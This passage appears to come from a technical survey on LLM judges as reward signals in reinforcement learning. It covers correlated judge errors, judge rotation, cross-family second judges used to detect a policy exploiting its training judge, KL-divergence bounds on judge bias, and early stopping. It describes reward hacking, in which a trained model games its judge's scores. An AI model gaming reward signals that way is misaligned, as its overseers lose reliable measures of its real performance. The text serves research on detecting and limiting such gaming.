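times that of a single judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. With that correlation, nine judges would reduce a typical bias of 0.1 to 0.068, and no number of judges could bring it below 0.062. Kohli measured errors in classification, so the figure for scores may differ. In these tests, the panel's majority vote was never clearly better than the best single model.

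*CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes rotating through the judges, which cancels the differences between their offsets without extra queries. The panel's shared offset remains, and it can be large. The average score from Sunkavalli's 12 models was 88 points below the human scores.

A second judge may be more useful for detecting when the model exploits the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades answers during training with a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant and doesn't affect whether they rise or fall, so if the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models for the same purpose and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. Each model agreed with human graders about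 as well as human graders agree with one another. Neither check detects a bias that all the judges share.

### Staying near tested policies

The learner can also limit how far it moves from policies that an expert has checked, much as the robot hand limited the divergence between successive policies. If the judge's errors on a tested policy's answers are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation B, a new policy at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of K from it has an average bias of at most

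B√(2K).

With B = 0.1 and K = 0.5, the bias is at most 0.1. Multiplying the divergence by 16 multiplies this bound by 4. But the same limit restricts how much the true reward can improve, and the bound on the bias fails if the judge makes rare, large errors. In the table above, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 under the original policy. In the last row, the divergence is about 3.8, so the formula gives a maximum bias of 0.14, but the actual bias is 0.45.

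Stopping early would still have worked in that example, because the row with λ = 5 shows nearly all the possible improvement at a divergence of about 0.66. But the judge's scores rise throughout, so they can't be used to decide where to stop. To decide when to stop in the experiments that updated only the proxy's instructions, Ye and Benton had the expert score about 100 answers after every 50 training steps. They stopped as soon as the expert's scores had clearly fallen, because they found the damage hard to reverse.
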